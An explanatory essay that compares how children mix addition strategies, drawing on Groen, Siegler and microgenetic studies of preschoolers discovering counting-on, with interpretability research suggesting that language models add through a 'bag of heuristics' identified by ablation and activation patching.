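# Children's mixed arithmetic strategies and the "bag of heuristics" in language models

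## Strategies in a child and mechanisms in a language model

Children who are learning to add small numbers use several methods over the same period. A six-year-old may count on her fingers for one problem and recall the answer to the next. Psychologists call each method a strategy, meaning a procedure that by itself takes a person from a problem to an answer. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also add small numbers, and researchers who examine their internal computations describe something that looks similar. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that several models answer sums through a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of small overlapping rules, rather than a single algorithm. How similar the two cases are depends on whether a model's heuristics are the same kind of thing as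 a child's strategies.

### Four ways to solve 3 + 5

The slowest strategy is counting-all, which psychologists also call the sum strategy. To add 3 and 5, the child counts out three fingers ("1, 2, 3"), counts out five more ("1, 2, 3, 4, 5"), and then counts them all from one to eight, for a total of sixteen counts. In counting-on, the child starts from one of the numbers and counts up by the other. Starting from 3 takes five counts ("4, 5, 6, 7, 8"), while starting from 5 takes only three ("6, 7, 8"). Counting on from the larger number is called the min strategy because the smaller number (the minimum) determines how many counts it takes.

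A child who uses decomposition breaks a sum into easier ones she already knows. For 3 + 5, she might split the 5 into 3 and 2, then recall that 3 + 3 is 6 and 6 + 2 is 8, without counting. The strategy is more useful with bigger numbers. *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities* (Vogel and De Smedt, 2021) gives the example of 8 + 6, which becomes 8 + 2 = 10 and then 10 + 4 = 14. Retrieval means recalling the answer from memory in a single step. When retrieval does not produce an answer the child trusts, she can fall back on any slower procedure, which psychologists then call a backup strategy.

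The number of counts a strategy requires is only a rough guide to how much effort it takes. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, the psychologist Robert Siegler (1988) pointed out that young children take longer and make more mistakes per count when they start from an arbitrary number than when they start from one. A strategy with fewer counts is therefore not always better.

### Identifying a child's strategy

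Much of this behaviour can be seen or heard. Schiffman and Laski (2018), in *Materials count*, gave 29 kindergartners twelve single-digit sums each, and the experimenter noted whether a child counted aloud or used fingers. If the strategy was still unclear, the experimenter asked how the child had "figured it out". An answer counted as retrieval only if it came within about three seconds. Two raters coded the records independently and agreed 91% of the time.

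Other researchers ask the child after every problem how she solved it. They have to ask right away, because at the end of a session she can only say in general terms how she adds. Even immediate reports can be wrong. Siegler describes children who said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. In *The influence of home environmental factors on kindergarten children's addition strategy use*, the experimenters went by what they had seen whenever it conflicted with what the child said.

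Timing supplies a check that needs neither visible behaviour nor the child's own account. In *Adolescents' Functional Numeracy Is Predicted by Their School Entry Number System Knowledge*, children from second grade onward spoke their answers into a microphone that recorded the time since the problem appeared. Each strategy predicts its own pattern of times. If a child always uses the min strategy, the time T for the sum of m and n should follow

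T = a + b × (the smaller of m and n),

where a is the time it takes to read the problem and say the answer, and b is the time for one count. The sums 3 + 5 and 3 + 9 should then take equally long. Under counting-all, 3 + 9 takes longer, because the time grows with the total.

### How a transformer answers "3 + 5 ="

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or numbers). The prompt "3 + 5 =" is four tokens. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one more token.

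The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to them. Its attention component moves information from one position in the text to another. Its MLP component (a multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each position separately and computes something new from what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a running sum. In a simplified form that omits some rescaling steps, the vector at the "=" position after L layers is

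h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + (attention_2 + MLP_2) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L),

where h_0 is the vector for "=" itself. From the last vector the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a score that a standard formula then converts into a probability. If "8" has the highest logit, 8 is the model's most probable answer.

At the start, the vector for "=" contains nothing about 3 or 5. In Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads (the units of an attention component) copy the two numbers and the operator to the "=" position, and that MLPs in the second half of the network then add the answer. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, traced this process in GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. They converted the vector at each intermediate layer into a token,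 as though the network ended there. The correct answer appeared as early as layer 26 for sums below 100, but only around layers 35 to 40 for sums of larger numbers.

An MLP's contribution is itself the sum of contributions from thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the current vector, and an output vector, which stays the same for every prompt. The neuron adds its output vector to the running total in proportion to its activation. If the output vector favours "8", an active neuron raises the logit of "8" a little, and many neurons can do so during the same forward pass.

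Counting takes a child longer when there is more to count, but a language model's forward pass uses the same number of layers for 3 + 5 as for 387 + 456. The model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, which takes an additional forward pass for each token.

### Ablation and activation patching

Interpretability researchers can alter one component in the middle of a model's computation and see how the answer changes, which psychologists cannot do with a child. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. If ablating a component spoils the answer to 3 + 5, the component mattered, but it may have helped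 the model to recognise digits rather than to add them.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "2 + 4 =" and saves the outputs of its components. She then runs it on "3 + 5 =", replacing one component's output with the saved one. Both prompts are additions in the same format, so the patch changes only what depends on the particular numbers. If the logit of "6" rises and the logit of "8" falls, the component carries information that helps determine the answer. Researchers use many such tests to identify a circuit, the subset of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task, and they check it by ablating everything outside it.

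Heimersheim and Nanda warn that disabling parts of a model can mislead researchers. Suppose that either of two components is enough to produce "8". Disabling one changes nothing, because the other still works, so a researcher who disables components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The researcher could find both by copying each component's activity separately from the run on 3 + 5 into a run on a different sum and checking whether "8" returns. If the answer needs both components together, disabling either one spoils it, and copying only one doesn't restore it. This matters for the comparison with children because disabling components one at a time would overlook two complete methods that could substitute for each other. Networks do contain some redundancy of this kind. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components made up for about 70% of the effect that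 researchers had removed.

### Two senses of "coexist"

A child alternates between strategies. She might count on to solve one problem and retrieve the answer to the next, and whichever strategy she uses produces the full answer. In a language model, many parts of the network can contribute to a single answer, with their contributions added together.

A hypothetical example shows how combining heuristics differs from choosing a single strategy. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 8. One neuron adds one point to the logits of all numbers from 6 to 10, another does the same for all even numbers, and a third for 2, 5, 8, 11 and so on in steps of three. The number 8 then gains three points, and no other number gains more than two. Together the neurons produce the right answer, but none of them could have done so alone. The neuron for numbers from 6 to 10, for example, raises the logit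 of 7 as much as that of 8.

Decomposition is a single procedure, even though the child joins two known sums to reach the answer, because the second step starts from the result of the first. The three neurons, by contrast, contribute independently, and the order of their contributions does not affect the total. Both kinds of coexistence can also occur together. A network could use one group of neurons for small sums and another for large ones, with contributions combining inside each group. Evidence that contributions combine therefore does not show that methods never alternate.

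### What averages hide

Children use a mixture of strategies to add, but for fifteen years, Siegler writes, psychologists accepted that first and second graders consistently used the min strategy, because average solution times rose in a straight line with the smaller number. In an earlier study, he had recorded both solution times and children's reports of how they solved the problems. The average times showed the same pattern, but the children reported five strategies and said they had used the min strategy on only about a third of trials. When Siegler sorted the times by reported strategy, the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variance on trials where children said they had used the min strategy, and for less than 40% under every other strategy. This agreement between reports and times is good evidence that the children had described what they did.

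A child's average solution times can rise in a straight line with the smaller number even when she mixes strategies. Imagine a child who, on half the trials of every problem, recalls the answer in two seconds, and on the other half uses the min strategy, taking two seconds plus one second per count. Her average time is 2 + 0.5 × (the smaller number) seconds. Someone who saw only the averages would infer that she always counts, at half a second per count, when in fact she counts on only half the trials and takes a full second per count.

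Research on circuits runs the same risk, because the usual methods score each component's importance on many prompts and average the scores. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They gave a standard method a set of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, half of them additions and half questions about which object was in which box. The method returned a single circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 matches the full model's performance. A circuit found from addition prompts alone also scored 0.92 on addition, but −0.17 on the boxes. So a circuit can pass the standard test even when it combines two largely separate mechanisms.

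The important components vary from prompt to prompt, at least among single neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the most important 10% of components for each prompt in six tasks, including addition. When the components were whole attention heads and MLPs, typically about 80 to 90% of those selected for one prompt were also selected for at least half of the other prompts in the same task. For single neurons, the figure was about 4%. This variation may not mean that the model changes its method from prompt to prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied only how common the input tokens were, and found circuits that differed in structure but implemented the same computation. Similarly, a child who counts on with her left hand and then with her right is using the same strategy with different fingers.

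### Five questions for each case

The same questions can go to a group of children, to adults, or to a language model.

1. Does each method give an answer by itself? A child who counts on arrives at 8 whether or not she remembers the sum. For part of a network, the corresponding test is whether it can bring back the answer when a researcher patches it alone into a run on another sum.

2. Do the methods alternate from problem to problem, or combine within one answer? Only evidence about single trials or single prompts can settle this.

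3. Does anything choose between the methods according to difficulty? The choice need not be deliberate. Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, built a small neural network that tries to recall a sum and resorts to simulated finger-counting when its confidence falls below a threshold. That is enough to count as choosing, because a measure of how well recall is going determines which method runs.

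4. Does the mix shift gradually with experience? In children, as Vogel and De Smedt stress, all the strategies remain available while their shares change. Siegler's image for this is overlapping waves, each strategy rising and falling in frequency while others are still in use. A language model's experience is its training, since ordinary use leaves its weights unchanged, so the evidence has to come from copies that developers saved along the way.

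5. Does an understanding of the goal guide the discovery of new methods? A child who grasps what adding is meant to achieve could reject a procedure that counts one number twice before ever trying it. Without such a grasp, a learner would have to try the faulty procedure and drop it because of the wrong answers it gave. Training adjusts a language model's weights in whatever direction improves its predictions of the next token, which on its face resembles learning from wrong answers.

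## Children adding small numbers: several strategies in every grade

In 1972 the psychologists Groen and Parkman proposed that first graders solve small sums in one way, by counting on from the larger number, which is called the min strategy. They gave children sums no bigger than 5 + 4 and timed them as they chose an answer from buttons labelled 0 to 9. On average, solution times rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as the strategy predicts. Other researchers found the same pattern in Europe and North America, in standard and special education, and Siegler reports that it held for individual children as well as for groups.

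Siegler nevertheless concluded from children's reports that the min model was wrong. It had succeeded partly because researchers averaged data across the different methods children used.

### Five ways to count

The min model began as one of five candidates in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*. Suppes and Groen (1967) imagined a child with a mental counter that she can only set to a number or raise by one. She can add two numbers with it in five ways, which differ in how many steps they take.

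| Procedure | Steps for 2 + 6 | Steps for 6 + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start from 0 and count up by both numbers | 8 | 8 |
| Start from the first number | 6 | 2 |
| Start from the second number | 2 | 6 |
| Start from the smaller number | 6 | 6 |
| Start from the larger number (min strategy) | 2 | 2 |

If setting the counter takes a fixed time and each step takes a fixed time, each procedure implies a different ranking of sums from fastest to slowest. For example, a child who always starts from the first number should take longer on 2 + 6 than on 6 + 2, while a child who uses the min strategy should take the same time on both.

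Thirty first graders solved all 21 sums with totals up to 5 on each of three days. On the third day, the min strategy fitted their average times best. The fitted time was about 3.26 seconds for a sum that included a zero, plus 0.71 seconds for each unit of the smaller number. The children had probably not learned this procedure from their teachers because, as Suppes and Groen point out, most first-grade teachers taught no explicit procedure for small sums.

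Suppes and Groen warned that different children might use different procedures, in which case it would not make sense to average the times for each sum over all the children, as they had done. They also noted that a model with no counting could make exactly the same predictions if the child looked up answers in a mental table and some entries took longer to find than others. A good fit between the times and the smaller number is therefore consistent with counting on but doesn't prove that children do it.

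### One child at a time

Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, went on to fit the five models to each child separately. He tested 37 first graders, nearly the whole grade at a school in a prosperous suburb near San Francisco. Each child solved all 55 sums with totals up to 9 on five successive days, and Groen treated the first day as practice. He left out wrong answers, and also answers that took ten seconds or more, which he put down to boredom. (That rule could have removed some slow counting from one as well, though only 12 children gave any answers that slow.)

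The min model fitted the times of 20 of the 37 children. One child's times fitted counting from zero better, and the other 16 children's times fitted none of the five models. Even among the 20, the smaller number accounted for only 12% to 52% of the variance in a child's times across sums. When Groen pooled the 20 children's times, the figure rose to 57%. Averaging would probably raise the figure somewhat even if all 20 had always used the min strategy, because it cancels random fluctuations, but it also cancels real differences between the children.

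Groen found that the 20 children solved 1 + 1, 2 + 2, 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 much faster than the model predicted. They answered 4 + 4 about as quickly as 3 + 0, although the min strategy needs four counts for the first and none for the second. Groen suggested that they had memorized these doubles. When he gave the doubles a step count of zero, the model explained 76% of the variance instead of 57%, and the estimated time per count rose from 0.34 to 0.41 seconds. The longer time per count makes sense if the children recalled the doubles, because treating a fast answer to 4 + 4 as four counts makes counting look quicker than it is. About half of the children also seemed to have memorized 4 + 5 and 5 + 4.

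Groen's data already pointed to a mixture of strategies. He concluded that a large majority of the children used the min strategy "on some problems". In his account, however, the child counts on for certain sums and recalls the answers to others. He could not have detected a child who recalled 3 + 4 on Tuesday and counted it out on Wednesday, because he averaged each child's times for a sum over the four days before he fitted any model.

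Groen also distinguished algorithms, which always produce the correct answer, from heuristics, which may not. Both terms recur in research on language models. All five counting procedures are algorithms by this definition, but children use heuristics too. In an unpublished experiment Groen describes, fourth graders filled in the blank in equations such as 2 × 3 = 3 × _. Their errors suggested that most of them looked for a number on the left that was missing on the right and wrote it in, rather than applying the law of arithmetic they had been taught. This shortcut counts as a strategy because it takes the child all the way to an answer, which a single neuron's heuristic in a language model does not do.

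### What Siegler's reports added

Siegler's 1987 study, "The perils of averaging data over strategies", covered kindergartners, first graders and second graders. The children's average times fitted the min model, but they reported using five strategies.

Several strategies could appear in a grade because each child has a single habit and the habits differ, as Suppes and Groen had feared, or because each child uses several strategies. Siegler found mostly the second. Most children reported using at least three approaches.

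The choice of strategy also depended on the sum. Children used the min strategy most often when the smaller number was very small and the two numbers were far apart. They recalled answers most often when both numbers were small, and counted from one mainly when both were large. Siegler compares 9 + 1 with 5 + 5. Kindergartners and first graders used the min strategy considerably more often on 9 + 1, and counted from one more often on 5 + 5. Counting from one takes ten counts for either sum, leaving aside the time spent counting out the two numbers separately. Counting on from the larger number takes one count for 9 + 1 and five for 5 + 5, so the min strategy saves much more work on 9 + 1. The children behaved as though they were sensitive to this difference, and psychologists have used computer models of choice to study how that could happen.

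### A straight line without counting on

Average times are misleading because the strategy a child uses depends on the problem. Take a hypothetical child who never uses the min strategy. She either recalls an answer, which always takes her 2 seconds, or counts everything from one. She solves four sums ten times each. All four total 9, and counting from one takes her 10 seconds on each. Her performance differs between the sums only in how often she recalls the answer, which she does less often as the smaller number grows.

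| Sum | Trials recalled (2 seconds) | Trials counted from one (10 seconds) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 1 | 9 | 1 | 2.8 seconds |
| 7 + 2 | 8 | 2 | 3.6 seconds |
| 6 + 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.4 seconds |
| 5 + 4 | 6 | 4 | 5.2 seconds |

Her average time is exactly 2 + 0.8 × (the smaller number) seconds, so the min model fits perfectly, although she never counted on from the larger number and no single trial took close to her average time. Within each strategy, her times do not depend on the smaller number. The slope comes entirely from changes in how often she uses each strategy. A researcher who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that she counts on from the larger number at 0.8 seconds per count.

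The same table could come from ten children who each solved every sum once. For 8 + 1, nine would have recalled the answer and one would have counted. A researcher therefore can't tell from the averages whether each child uses several strategies or different children use different ones.

Children do sometimes count on, and when they do, their times rise with the smaller number, as the min model predicts. Those trials contributed to the slope of the straight line in the averaged data, but a shift towards slower strategies on harder sums may have contributed too. Researchers cannot separate the two effects using times averaged over strategies.

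### Whether children can report how they added

Siegler's conclusion depends on what the children told him. Groen had considered asking children about their methods but decided against it. He thought young children might say nothing useful or, worse, something totally misleading. He also thought that explaining a method aloud could change it. More elaborate questioning might get better answers, but it would also make the experimenter more likely to prompt the child by accident. In a later study, some children did misreport where they had started counting.

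The children's reports agreed with their solution times, which is the best evidence that they didn't make up their explanations. The size of the smaller number predicted solution times far better on trials where children reported the min strategy than on trials where they reported another one. If they had made up their explanations, it would have predicted times about equally well whichever strategy they reported. The children could not have arranged this difference, because it depended on a pattern across many trials.

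Some evidence also suggests that the questions did not greatly change how the children added. Averaged over all trials, their times gave the same straight line as in earlier studies that relied on times alone. This is weaker support than the first argument because, as the invented child shows, quite different mixtures of strategies can produce the same line. The questions might have changed the mixture without changing the line.

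Sorting trials by reported strategy also tests the reports only as a group. If children misreported one trial in twenty, the contrast between trials with different reported strategies could easily remain, so no single report is certain. Reports of recall are probably the least reliable. A child who says she just knew the answer may have counted too quickly to notice, and as recently as 2025 psychologists were still comparing first and sixth graders to find out whether fast answers to small sums come from memory or from automatic counting. Psychologists debate the same question more actively for adults. The dispute matters less for Siegler's main claim. Even if a child had really counted on very fast from the larger number every time she reported recall, she would still have counted from one on some trials and used decomposition on others.

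### Stages and overlapping waves

The min model was part of a wider view of development, in which children of a given age have one characteristic approach and later replace it with a better one. Siegler (2003), in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, compares this view to a staircase. In a well-known example he gives from outside arithmetic, an experimenter pours liquid into a glass of a different shape. 5-year-olds supposedly judge the amount by the liquid's height alone, while 7-year-olds supposedly reason about the pouring. In the version for addition, which he attributes to Ashcraft among others, children count from one when they start school, switch to counting from the larger number during first grade, and recall the answers by third or fourth grade.

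Siegler instead describes strategy use as overlapping waves. A new strategy starts out rare and becomes more common on the problems where it helps most, while older ones decline without disappearing. Siegler reports that even a child just starting first grade may recall the answer to a problem on one occasion and work it out on another, by counting either from one or from the larger number. Children keep using slower and less accurate strategies for years after mastering better ones.

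On this view, a child can get better at addition in several ways that the staircase treats as one. She can discover a new strategy, as psychologists have observed some preschoolers doing, or use her more advanced strategies more often. She can also match strategies to problems more closely, or carry them out faster and with fewer mistakes. A first grader who halves the time she needs for each count will solve problems much faster on average by the end of the year, even if her mixture of strategies has not changed. Falling solution times are therefore poor evidence that children have moved up a step.

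Siegler reports similar variety outside arithmetic, in how children identify words, spell, tell the time and recall lists in order.

### The same sum, twice

A child who uses different strategies for different sums would not refute the staircase view. The child could use one strategy at a time for each sum, such as recalling 2 + 2 and counting on for 7 + 3, and climb the staircase separately for each. Groen's account of the doubles has roughly this form. To test it, a researcher has to give the same child the same sum more than once and check which strategy the child uses each time.

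Siegler and Shrager (1984) gave children the same single-digit sum twice in close succession. Roughly a third of the children used a different strategy the second time, according to a summary by Siegler and Araya (2005) in Kail's *Advances in Child Development and Behavior*. In almost half of the changes where one strategy was more advanced than the other, the child had used the more advanced one first. Learning alone doesn't explain this. A child who counts out 3 + 4 might remember the answer the next time, but learning of that kind would make nearly all the changes run toward more advanced strategies.

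If a child drew afresh from the same mixture of strategies at both presentations, moves from counting to recall would be as common as moves from recall to counting. If she had permanently moved to a more advanced strategy, backward moves would be rare. Almost half of the changes were backwards, which is close to what a stable mixture would produce, with at most a slight drift forwards. Over such a short interval, the variation from trial to trial is much larger than any lasting progress.

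Siegler and Araya cite studies that found several addition strategies in people of every age from 4 to 70. A defender of stages could still attribute the children's mixed strategies to normal wavering between two stages, but the transition would then have to last a lifetime, and the stages would not describe people very well.

### The order that remains

The staircase view is right about the average order in which strategies become common. Across many children, counting from one is common early on, counting on from the larger number becomes common later, and recall later still. Siegler and Araya accept this general trend, and the overlapping waves theory has to account for it because the waves must peak in some order.

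Researchers disagree about how much the order tells us about an individual child. It is a fairly good guide to which strategy will be most common in a class, but a much worse guide to what one child will do on her next sum or when she will stop using a method. In studies of older children, many keep counting well beyond the age at which the staircase has them recalling everything. In a 2012 study by Gaidoschik, up to 27% of children still favoured counting at the end of first grade for additions and subtractions with numbers up to 10, and only a third could do them all automatically. Hopkins and colleagues reported in 2022 that third graders used the min strategy on 17% of basic additions. In a 2017 study by Hopkins and Bayliss, just over half of seventh graders were still using it for simple sums.

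These figures measure different things. The first is the share of children who preferred counting, the second is a share of trials, and the third is the share of children who counted at least some of the time, so the last two do not show that counting became more common between third and seventh grade. All three do show what matters for the staircase, that counting on does not end when recall begins. Some children also have good reason to keep counting. The third graders who still counted often made mistakes when the researchers forced them to recall the answer instead, which suggests that they had been counting because their memory was not yet reliable.

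With larger sums, a child's range of strategies can even widen with age. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun gave third and fifth graders problems such as 34 + 68. A child might add 30 and 60, then 4 and 8, and combine the results. She might instead add 60 to 34 and then add 8, or move 2 from the 34 to the 68 and add 32 and 70. Both grades used a set of nine strategies, but individual fifth graders used more of them than individual third graders did. Fluency in basic arithmetic explained part of the difference between the grades. This is plausible because most ways of breaking up a two-digit sum are only worth trying if the smaller sums inside it, such as 4 + 8, come easily.

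## Preschoolers observed while they discover a new counting strategy

Many of the children whom Groen and Siegler tested already knew the min strategy, but nobody had seen them discover it. Siegler and Jenkins (1989), in *How Children Discover New Strategies*, tried to observe the discovery as it happened. They chose 4- and 5-year-olds who could add by counting-all but gave no sign of knowing the min strategy. They gave these children addition problems for 11 weeks and identified the trial on which each child first counted on from the larger number.

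### Dense observation during a change

Psychologists call this approach microgenetic. *The microgenetic method* (1991) lists three features: researchers observe individual children throughout the period of a change, do so frequently relative to how fast the change happens, and analyse every trial to infer what produced the change. Testing a child at 5 and again at 6 could show that she had learned the min strategy in between, but not which sum she first used it on or how she had solved the sum just before.

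Siegler and Jenkins gave each child seven sums a session for about 30 sessions, roughly 200 in all. After each sum, they asked how the child had solved it and compared the reply with a video recording. Jones and VanLehn (1991), in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses*, add that the experimenter told the child whether the answer was right and gave a gold star if it was. As far as the researchers could find out, the children's schools taught only counting-all.

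Seven children found the min strategy, some within the first five sessions and others only after the 25th. Siegler's first report, written while the study was still running, gives the total number of children in the study as nine, while Jones and VanLehn give it as eight.

So much practice could change how children learn as well as how quickly. Children usually pick up the min strategy at 5 or 6, so the study probably led some of them to discover it earlier. Lancaster University's *Microgenetic method* lists the possible effect on how children learn as one of two continuing doubts about the approach, but concludes that the changes seem to match those in slower studies apart from their pace.

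### From sixteen counts to three

Jones and VanLehn break the move from counting-all to the min strategy into three independent changes. The child stops counting out the second number separately and lets that count run on into the total. She puts the larger number first. Finally, she says the first number instead of counting up to it. For 3 + 5, the changes can produce this sequence:

| Method | What the child counts | Number of counts |
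|---|---|---|
| Counting-all | 1 to 3, then 1 to 5, then 1 to 8 | 16 |
| One continuous count | 1 to 3, then 4 to 8 | 8 |
| One continuous count, larger number first | 1 to 5, then 6 to 8 | 8 |
| Min strategy | says "5", then 6 to 8 | 3 |

All eight children in Jones and VanLehn's account invented the continuous count, and some of them began to put the larger number first while still counting from one. Only one child ever counted on from the first number in the problem, which might seem like another natural intermediate step. That child did so on six trials, after already finding the min strategy.

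Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026), in *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, looked for the continuous count in children who were learning at their own pace. They tested 207 Swiss children every six months from age 4½ to 7½. Of these, 57 used all three of the finger methods that the researchers distinguished: counting-all, the continuous count, and counting-on. In 40 of the 57, the continuous count appeared no earlier than counting-all and no later than counting-on, as one would expect if it were a step between them. The evidence for this is limited, because only 13 children showed the three methods one after another. Most of the rest first showed two of them in the same session, and with tests six months apart, the researchers could not tell which came first. Other children skipped the continuous count altogether.

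The continuous count was also error-prone. At 6½, children who used their fingers got 47% of sums right with it and 73% with counting-all. Jones and VanLehn had suggested a possible reason: on the second hand, the spoken number no longer matches the number of raised fingers. In 3 + 5, the child says "4" as she raises the first finger of that hand. If the mismatch confuses her, she will make fewer mistakes when the second number is small, which would give her a reason to start with the larger number.

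### Discovery without failure

Siegler and Jenkins found few signs that the children were stuck when they discovered the min strategy, although many theories of learning hold that people change their methods when they get stuck. Jones and VanLehn list six of the sums on which children first used the strategy: 2 + 5, 4 + 1, 3 + 1, 1 + 24, 5 + 2 and 4 + 3. All but 1 + 24 are easy, and some of the children had already solved the same sum correctly by another method. The children took longer than usual on the sum where they made the discovery and on those just before it, so something may have been changing in how they worked, but their error rates showed no sign of difficulty.

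Siegler and Jenkins suggested that getting stuck matters for discovery mainly when a new strategy has to produce different answers from the old one. The min strategy gives the same answers as counting-all with less work, so a child can discover it while she is already solving problems correctly.

In the eighth week they tried to encourage the min strategy with "challenge" problems that paired a large number with a small one, such as 2 + 23. Counting-all takes 50 counts for this sum, and the min strategy takes two. In an early report, Siegler credited these problems with prompting both discoveries and wider use of the strategy, but the completed study supported only the claim about wider use. Jones and VanLehn write that no child discovered the strategy on a challenge problem, although their own list of discovery problems includes 1 + 24. Grupe and Bray (1997), in *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners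 Solving Addition Problems*, give percentages for the original study. With seven discoverers, these work out to five discoveries on sums of two small numbers, one on a sum with a larger single-digit number, and one on a challenge problem.

Grupe and Bray's own study makes large numbers look more helpful. They gave 27 kindergartners 12 sums a session, twice a week for 12 weeks. Each session had six sums of small numbers, three with one larger single-digit number, and three challenge problems. Children first used the min strategy equally often on the three types. Since small sums made up half the set, a child was about twice as likely to discover the strategy on any given larger sum as on a small one. Still, the children answered at least 78% of sums correctly on the trials where they first used a strategy, so they did not need to fail first. Some of these "discoveries" may only be the first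 time the researchers saw a child use a strategy, because Grupe and Bray also count first uses of counting aloud from one, which most six-year-olds have probably done before.

### The slow spread of the min strategy

After discovering the min strategy, the children still mostly counted in other ways. Before the challenge problems, they used it on 15% of the trials on which they counted. Within two sessions of the first challenge problems, this rose to 65%, and the gain lasted when the experimenters went back to ordinary sums such as 7 + 4. Even then, the children used an older way of counting on about a third of these trials. The challenge problems probably helped because the min strategy took so much less effort on them than the older strategies did.

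The children also differed in how well they could explain what they had done. Some described the new method the first time they used it, and one called it a "smart answer". Others were unaware that they had done anything new. Jones and VanLehn report that the more aware children later used the min strategy on about 60% of their counting trials, while the less aware children used it on fewer than 10%.

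This comparison rests on only seven discoverers, and those who understood addition better may have been better at both explaining and using the method. Crowley and Siegler's *Explanation and Generalization in Young Children’s Strategy Learning* provides some evidence that explanations themselves help. In their research, being able to explain a new strategy helped children keep using it despite competing strategies, whether they thought of the explanation themselves or learned it from the experimenter.

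A child can also use a strategy regularly before she can report it. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes a study by Siegler and Stern in which German second graders solved problems such as 18 + 5 − 5 once a week for eight weeks. The shortcut is to ignore the two fives and answer 18. If a child answered within four seconds with no sign of calculating, but said she had added and subtracted, the researchers inferred that she had used the shortcut without being aware of it. By this measure, almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they first reported it. Average solution times fell suddenly, from 12 seconds on the three trials before the first unreported use to under three seconds on the trial where it occurred.

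Children who practised only problems of this type used the shortcut consistently for the rest of the session in which they first reported it. But a week later, fewer than 35% of them used it on each of the first four problems. By the end of that later session, more than 90% were using it again. Bower's *Learning in Waves* reports Siegler's summary of about 50 microgenetic studies, which found that children often return to older methods for a while after discovering better ones.

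Krenger and colleagues' data show the same gradual change over years. The table gives the share of sums solved by each method among children who used their fingers at least once in the session.

| Method | Age 5 | Age 6 | Age 7 | Age 7½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting-all on fingers | 28% | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| Continuous count on fingers | 17% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Counting-on with fingers | 2% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
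| Other finger methods | 8% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| No visible finger use | 46% | 54% | 72% | 80% |

Of the 112 six-year-olds who used their fingers, 43 used more than one of the three main finger methods in a single session. The last row of the table covers silent counting as well as recall, so the children did more counting-on than the figures show.

### The goal sketch

In about 30 sessions, the preschoolers invented several ways to add. Siegler and Jenkins saw no child adopt a strategy that broke the rules of addition, such as leaving out part of the second number to save effort or counting the first number twice.

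Siegler explains this with a "goal sketch", a basic understanding that any method of adding must represent both numbers and include both in the total. Counting the first number twice fails because it leaves out the second. The min strategy meets both requirements, provided the child accepts that saying "5" can stand for counting five things. On this account, a child can reject a faulty method before trying it. *SCADS*, a computer simulation of strategy discovery, includes such a filter.

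More direct evidence comes from children's judgements of strategies they do not use. Siegler cites his 1994 work with Crowley, in which 5-year-olds could evaluate both familiar and new strategies. Children who did not yet use the min strategy judged it to be smarter than an illegitimate strategy that was equally new to them, and as smart as their usual strategy of counting from one. Experience with the min strategy can't explain these judgements, because the children had shown no sign of having used it.

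### Understanding or feedback

Jones and VanLehn argue that children could avoid faulty strategies without understanding addition. Their program, GIPS, starts with counting-all but has no principles of addition or counting. It keeps track of the conditions under which each step has worked, and sometimes tries a step earlier than usual. If the step still works, the program drops the condition it no longer needs. This is how it moves from counting-all to the continuous count and then to the min strategy. It also tries steps that would give wrong answers, and abandons them after feedback that they fail. The preschoolers had feedback too, since the experimenter told them after every sum whether they were right.

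This shows that feedback can be enough in principle, but GIPS has an easier task than the children did. It gets feedback on individual steps, while the children heard only whether the final answer was right and had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong. GIPS also has to try faulty steps before it can reject them, whereas Siegler and Jenkins recorded no illegitimate strategies. They may have missed some, because a child who tries a faulty method once and drops it looks much like a child who has miscounted. In *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms*, Crowley, Schrager and Siegler (1997) argue that neither understanding nor learned associations alone can explain why children's strategies are so varied yet so constrained, and they propose that the two interact.

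Baroody, Tiilikainen and Tai (2006), in *The application and development of an addition goal sketch*, challenge the evidence from children's judgements. They interviewed 20 kindergartners about correct and incorrect procedures and recorded which ones the children used. If a goal sketch works as Siegler proposes, children who have one should recognise counting-on as correct before they use it, but the results did not support this. Baroody and colleagues conclude that children need a qualitative leap in understanding before they can evaluate or learn such an advanced procedure.

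The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem. A child could find counting-on smarter than an obviously faulty method and still be unsure that it is correct. She might know that the total must include both numbers without seeing how a single spoken word can stand for one of them. She would then have a goal sketch, but one too weak for her to recognise every legitimate strategy. Baroody and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that a goal sketch lets children recognise good new strategies in advance than against the idea that it helps them rule out bad ones.

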